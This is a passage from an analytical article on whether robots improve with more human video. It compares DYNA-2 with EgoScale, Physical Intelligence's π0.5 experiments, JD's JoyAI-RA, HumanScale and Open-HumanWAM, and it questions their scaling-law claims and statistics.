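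*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which used recordings from hand-held grippers, had an exponent of about 0.30. EgoScale used bare-handed video and improved about as fast, so bare-handed video is probably not why Dyna's robots improved slowly. However, tasks, scoring rules and robot data differ between all three projects. EgoScale's robot hands resemble human ones, and its labels include the fingers. Either could explain why it improved faster than Dyna's robots.

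Zheng and colleagues also trained a policy without human video, a comparison missing from Dyna's results. Pretraining on the full set of human video improved average task completion by more than 55% over this baseline. On most tasks it also beat pretraining on the matched human and robot recordings alone, even though the full set was noisier and unrelated to the robot.

The benefit extended to a robot with a very different hand. The Unitree G1 has three fingers and seven joints per hand, and human video raised its success rate by more than 30 points on both tasks the researchers tried. For this robot, they did need the middle stage, which included some recordings from the G1 itself.

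### Does a lower error mean a better robot?

Zheng and colleagues write that the error on human video "closely tracks" task completion and strongly predicts it. They show the two trends side by side but give no correlation coefficient.

A correlation coefficient would be weak evidence anyway. There are only five models, and both measures improved each time the amount of video grew. Any two measures that improve steadily with more video will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other, just as children's height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age.

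A more demanding test would compare models trained on the same amount of video whose errors differ, for example because they used different labels or training times. If the model with the lower error still did better on the robot, developers could use the error to choose between training recipes as well as between amounts of data. Allshire and colleagues came closer to this with 16 checkpoints that varied in design and training, but they measured error on robot recordings. EgoScale shows that more human video of this kind reduced error and improved robot performance up to 20,000 hours.

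More video with hand labels doesn't always help, either. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), which compared ways to label human video, robots did better when the amount of video rose from 1,000 to 3,000 hours, but their success rate fell to 55.0% at 5,000 hours. The researchers suspect this was because errors in hand tracking varied between sources. With labels based on latent actions instead, success on the same tests rose from 63.3% at 1,000 hours to 80.0% at 3,000 and 85.0% at 5,000. EgoScale's smooth curve may be due in large part to consistent hand tracking.

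### Was Dyna first?

The two projects compare as follows:

| | EgoScale | DYNA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Human video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours |
| Amounts tested | Five | Four |
| Action labels | Wrist motion and 22 finger joints | Wrist poses and grasp signals |
| The model learns to predict | Actions | Actions and video |
| Offline tests | People | People and unseen robots |
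| R² on human video | 0.9983 | 0.919 |
| Score on physical robots | 30% to 71%, five tasks | 20% to 53%, 14 tasks |

Dyna Robotics' claim to the first human-to-robot scaling law is wrong as worded. EgoScale had already fitted a scaling law to human video and shown that robots improved with more hours of it, using no robot data in pretraining. GEN-0 left Dyna a narrower claim, to be the first to find such a law with video of bare hands, but earlier work had done that too.

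In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that EgoScale had revealed the "first-ever scaling law for robot dexterity". The company had used the same video to train GR00T N1.7, a three-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore test this model, which they can't do with DYNA-2, but testing one finished model can't confirm a scaling law.

EgoScale also had a forerunner, *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025). Researchers trained a model on a million short clips of people's hands and on subsets as small as 1% of them. They tested it on reaching for objects in unseen rooms and measured the distance between the predicted fingers and the object. That distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The clips total only about 240 hours if they run at 30 frames a second,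 so EgoScale, and later Dyna, extended this kind of trend to much more data.

Dyna fitted a formula to errors on robots, whereas EgoScale fitted one only to errors on people and reported a robot trend without a formula. That difference could support Dyna's claim over EgoScale, but *HumanScale* had fitted a formula to robot errors in June 2026, two months before Dyna. *HumanScale*'s model was also a world-action model that learned to predict video, so Dyna wasn't the first to combine that objective with a scaling law either. However, *HumanScale* measured the error after post-training on robot data, while Dyna measured it before training its model on any robot data.

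That test is new among these projects. Dyna also covered by far the widest range of dataset sizes, reaching fifty times EgoScale's largest dataset. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), a study from the Chinese retailer JD released the same month as DYNA-2, went up to about 53,000 hours by topicqueue's estimate. Dyna also varied the amount of unlabelled video separately, which EgoScale didn't attempt but Zheng and colleagues had listed among the next things to try.

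## Other tests of human video, with and without robot data

Dyna kept robot data out of pretraining and then used at most ten hours of it per task. It is betting that human video can replace most of the robot data developers would otherwise have to collect. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general robot models, has published evidence for the different view that human video mainly makes a large robot dataset more useful.

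Researchers can test whether human video replaces robot data or amplifies it by adding the same human video to models that have seen different amounts of robot data. If it replaces robot data, it should help most when robot data is scarce, and less as the model learns the same things from additional robot data. If it amplifies robot data, the benefit should be small at first and grow with the robot dataset.

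### Fourteen hours of human video for π0.5

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this test on π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. People wearing a head camera and two small wrist cameras recorded 14 hours of video, three to five hours for each of four tasks. The video showed something missing from the robot demonstrations. For example, robots had put eggs into cartons, but only people had sorted them by colour. The researchers post-trained π0.5 on an even mixture of human video and the most similar robot data, then tested whether it could do what only the people had shown.

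| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |
| Mean | | 42% | 66% |

Kareer and colleagues write that human video can nearly double performance, and Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) also reports a gain of about twofold. The scores in the table rise by 57% on average and double only for the spice rack and the dresser. The ratio understates the egg result, though, because a robot that puts eggs into two cartons at random gets about half right.

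The researchers then repeated the experiment with less pretraining. The first model was trained on images and text, with no robot data. The next four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's data from the robots under test. The last version added data from many other robots. The researchers introduced the 14 hours of human video only after this pretraining.

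Human video didn't help when the policy had no robot pretraining or only 25% of it. At 75% and above it clearly helped, and it helped most after pretraining that included the other robots. On the dresser task, human video brought no gain up to 50% and may have done harm. In egg sorting, the policy without human video stopped improving at about 60% of the pretraining data, while the policy with it kept improving. The amplifier view predicts this pattern.

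Some of the growth may come from how the tasks are scored. In a five-step task like the lockbox example, if a weak robot's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts it completes rises from 3% to 8%. If a strong robot's rate rises from 85% to 95%, its share rises from 44% to 77%. This could apply to the spice rack and the dresser, where an attempt passes or fails, but it explains less about the other two tasks, where the score counts objects or eggs in the right place.

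Kareer and colleagues also examined how the models represented human and robot recordings. With little pretraining, the two sets of representations were quite separate, but with more varied pretraining they overlapped. This fits the idea that the model had learned to treat a person as one more kind of robot.

For the eggs and the dresser, human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the robot under test. For clearing a table, human video and 7.45 hours of demonstrations from a different robot arm were both clearly worse than data from the robot under test.

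The experiment leaves a large question about DYNA-2 open, because it used only three hours of human video. That is far too little to teach a model about the world in general, so only robot pretraining could provide the variety needed for that. A million hours of human video might provide it instead. The method also needed robot data because the researchers found it hard to judge how far a person's hand was open while it held something. They left the grasp out of the human labels, and the model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

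### Five more hours, in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, tried the same kind of mixture with much less robot data for each task. They work at Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale, which has an obvious interest in the value of human recordings. They post-trained π0.5 on five hours of robot demonstrations, and then trained another copy on the same five hours plus five hours of people doing the same tasks. Their post describes three tasks and gives results for two:

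| Task | Familiar scenes, robot data only | Familiar scenes, human video added | Unseen scenes, robot data only | Unseen scenes, human video added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object into a container | 70% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Cup onto a saucer | 65% | 55% | 30% | 45% |

Human video raised success in unseen scenes by 15 to 20 points and lowered it in familiar ones by 10. Doriwala and colleagues emphasise that the gap between familiar and unseen scenes shrank, from 50 points to 20 for the container and from 35 to 10 for the cup. But at least a third of that reduction came from the drop in familiar scenes.

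The post calls the results conclusive, which is too strong. Its later description, a modest but consistent improvement, is about right. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be after 20 attempts. If each rate does come from 20 attempts, two equally good policies would differ by at least as much as these did in unseen scenes about 30% of the time on the container task and half the time on the cup task. Pooling the two tasks gives a rise from 25% to 42.5%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

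The copy trained with human video also had twice as much data, covering a wider range of objects. Five more hours of robot demonstrations with the same objects might have helped just as much, or more. Because π0.5 had already learned from a large robot dataset, the study can't show what human video does for a model without that training. The study is a small test of the amplifier view under conditions where Kareer and colleagues would expect it to hold.

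The team had set the robot's overhead camera at the height and angle of a person's head camera, and the robot's scores once became alarmingly bad because someone had bumped the camera mount. Matching a person's viewpoint is easy on a laboratory bench, but a company that buys footage from thousands of kitchens can't arrange it for each one.

### JD's tests with and without robot pretraining

JD trained the full version of its robot model, *JoyAI-RA 0.5*, on more than 53,000 hours of human video, 11,000 hours of simulation and 8,000 hours of real robot data. JD's researchers varied the human video in two separate experiments.

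The EgoLive experiment pretrained the policy only on EgoLive, JD's own collection of over 20,000 hours of human video, using nested subsets from 10% to 100%. Every version started from existing open models and received the same robot post-training. The world-model experiment varied how much of the whole 53,000-hour collection it used, but only to train the part of the system that predicts how a scene will change. The robot data stayed the same throughout.

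| Experiment | Human video | Robot data in pretraining | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoLive | 2,000 hours | No | 47.8 | 37.6 |
| EgoLive | 20,000 hours | No | 85.6 | 60.2 |
| World model | 5,300 hours | Yes | 83.1 | 56.9 |
| World model | 13,000 hours | Yes | 89.4 | 67.7 |
| World model | 53,000 hours | Yes | 97.5 | 72.4 |

The scores are out of 100 and give credit for partly finished tasks. New conditions include unfamiliar objects, positions, backgrounds and lighting.

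JD reports no sign of a plateau, and the scores did rise at every step. But in the world-model experiment, improvement in new conditions slowed markedly. Between 5,300 and 13,000 hours, the score rose at a rate of 27 points per tenfold increase in hours, and after that at only 8. In familiar conditions the rate hardly changed, but a score of 97.5 leaves almost no room for improvement.

The slowdown could also be chance. In the EgoLive experiment, JD tested each model in new conditions, with ten attempts at each of eight tasks. With 80 attempts per model, the difference between two models has a margin of error of up to 15 points. If the world-model experiment's tests were about as large, it would need several times as many attempts to show whether there is a plateau.

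The EgoLive experiment is the closer parallel to DYNA-2 because it kept robot data out of the policy's pretraining. topicqueue compared the two companies' claims using the range of the world-model experiment, and said that a conclusion two groups reach independently is harder to dismiss than one group's. That is fair, but the independent support for pretraining on human video without robot data covers only 2,000 to 20,000 hours, a range EgoScale had already covered.

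Together, JD's experiments offer a rough check on the two views. In new conditions, ten times more human video reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by 36% in both the EgoLive experiment (from 62.4 to 39.8) and the world-model experiment (from 43.1 to 27.6). With robot data in pretraining, the robot started at a higher level, but the proportional benefit of more human video was the same. On these figures, human video worked without robot data and was still as useful when robot data was added. The percentages match partly by luck, since the experiments used different training and different amounts of video. For comparison, each tenfold increase in human video reduced the shortfall on Dyna's 14 tasks by 17%.

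Simply pooling human and robot recordings works badly. JD's full system relates people to robots in two ways, through latent actions inferred from video and through a common description of hand and gripper movement. It scored 75.5 in new conditions, and 29.8 with both removed.

### Comparing human video with robot data directly

*HumanScale* compared models pretrained on human video with models pretrained on the same number of hours of real robot recordings, from 100 to 5,000 hours. After the same robot post-training, human video could give the lower error in predicting a robot's actions, which the researchers attribute to the diversity of the footage. Human video also costs much less per hour to record, so even equal errors would have favoured it. But the result depends on the robot recordings used in the comparison, and a more varied robot dataset could reverse it.

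JD's previous model gives some idea of what human video adds to robot data. *JoyAI-RA 0.1* (2026) reports that pretraining on both EgoLive and JD's robot data gave better results in simulation than pretraining on the robot data alone. On a real robot, adding human video raised the average score from 0.56 to 0.74.

*Open-HumanWAM*, the open project with training sets of up to 50,000 hours, offers the widest set of comparisons. It pretrained one model on human video alone and another on human and robot data, then gave both robot post-training on tidy simulated scenes. In tidy scenes, the human-only model succeeded in 92.1% of attempts and the mixed model in 92.7%. In scenes with random changes, the figures were 68.9% and 84.6%.

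So robot data in pretraining made almost no difference when test conditions matched those in post-training, but a large difference when they did not. This weakens the case for replacing robot data with human video, since variety is supposed to be human video's strength. However, the mixed model also received a picture of the desired result with each task, which may explain part of its lead.

Pretraining on human video alone still helped physical robots a great deal. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting, a model pretrained only on human video succeeded in 67.5% of attempts across four tasks, compared with 2.5% for a model without human pretraining. Both models had robot post-training. This is among the strongest evidence for human video in this field, because the gap is far too wide to be luck even if each task had only ten attempts.

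The mixed model could also attempt tasks on a physical robot without post-training. Pretraining with 14,600 hours of robot data gave it a 20.0% success rate across 20 tasks, and adding 45,900 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. Dyna's zero-shot tests measured only predictions, so they can't show whether DYNA-2 would complete any task before post-training.

### Which movements improve

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a robot's movement benefit from human video. The researchers trained every model on the same 350 hours or so of real and simulated robot data, and added 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video. Human clips made up 75% of the training examples at every size, so models with less human video saw the same clips more often. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, for the same number of steps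 each time. These controls address several doubts about Dyna's data ladder, although on a much smaller scale.

With a hundred times as much human video, the error in predicting where a robot's wrist would move fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot. That is roughly 5% to 11% for each tenfold increase, compared with 15% for Dyna's unseen robots. Errors for wrist rotation and the fingers did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that differences between human and robot hands and errors in hand tracking limit transfer mainly to large movements.

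If this holds at larger scales, the average error could fall without any improvement in the movements that precise work needs. EgoScale's robot did get better at tasks that need skilful fingers as it was trained on more human video, so better hand tracking or far more video than Yuan and colleagues used might overcome the limit.

Success rates improved only slightly. After post-training on simulated kitchen tasks, a vision-language-action model went from 38.3% to 43.8%, and a world-action model from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about 9 points, and neither rise is convincing on its own.

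The world-action model had lower errors, but the vision-language-action model improved slightly more with additional human video. This does not support the idea that a world-action model such as DYNA-2 improves more with each extra hour of video. However, the two models started from networks of very different sizes, and neither was trained on more than a small fraction of Dyna's data.

### General web video at Rhoda AI

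These projects all use footage filmed from a person's own viewpoint, mostly with estimates of how the hands moved. Rhoda AI instead relies on general internet video. The Robot Report wrote that the company came out of stealth in March 2026 with $450 million in funding. Its model generates video predicting how a scene should develop, and the robot acts on the prediction. Its chief executive, Jagdeep Singh, argues that internet video can teach a model how the world moves, which language and still images cannot. If he is right, developers may be able to get much of their pretraining data without headsets.

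*Open-HumanWAM* falls between the two approaches. About 41,000 of its 50,000 hours are first-person clips from the internet, with hand movements estimated afterwards. Its researchers discarded more than half of the original web footage for reasons such as hands out of view, jumps in the tracking or long periods when nothing happened.

### Replies to DYNA-2

No other laboratory appears to have repeated Dyna's experiment. topicqueue thought that if someone else reproduced the scaling curve, it would be a bigger story than the launch, and the budget question would then be how much human video a company can get labelled.

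*Open-HumanWAM*, published in November 2026, is the most substantial response so far. It cites DYNA-2 among the studies that establish the value of human video and does not dispute DYNA-2's figures. It says these studies leave open how much diversity and robot supervision a model needs.

Its log-linear law for success in simulation supports Dyna's general finding with different data and a different model. It can't confirm Dyna's exponent, which describes prediction error, and its range ends well below the step from 100,000 to a million hours. But the project has released its video collection, training code and models, so others can check its scaling law in a way they can't check Dyna's.

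### Replacing robot data or amplifying it

*HumanScale* recommends learning about the world from human video first, then using a small amount of robot data to connect that knowledge to a particular robot body. The best argument for this order is that people can film themselves in far more places than a company can send robots, and that several groups have now found that robots improve when only the amount of human video increases.

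Those who see human video as an amplifier can point out that the robots in these experiments still needed robot data before they could do anything. The results of Kareer and colleagues also suggest that a model trained on too little robot data may gain nothing from human video.

Much of the disagreement comes from using human video at different stages. Kareer and colleagues added a few hours of it at the end of training to teach particular tasks, while Dyna used it at the beginning to teach general knowledge, so both could be right. In EgoScale, after pretraining on human video and a short stage of matched human and robot recordings, a robot could learn new tasks largely from human demonstrations. A large robot dataset is therefore not the only way to prepare a model to learn from people.

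Some developers doubt that human video alone can ever be enough. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, told a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that physical AI has to learn by acting in the real world (董, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*). He expects a robot that handles common tasks out of the box to require about 100 million hours of data. By the earlier calculation, collecting that much through teleoperation would take 50,000 robots and their operators a year. Few companies could afford to collect it all with robots, so even someone who shares Yao's view has a reason to want human video for part of the total.

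The robot data needed "at the end" also adds up across tasks. At ten hours per task, a company that wanted its robots to do 1,000 tasks would collect 10,000 hours, more than all the real robot data in JD's pretraining collection. At ten minutes per task, as with Dyna's bottle cap, the total would be only 167 hours, but Dyna's robot succeeded at that task about half of the time.
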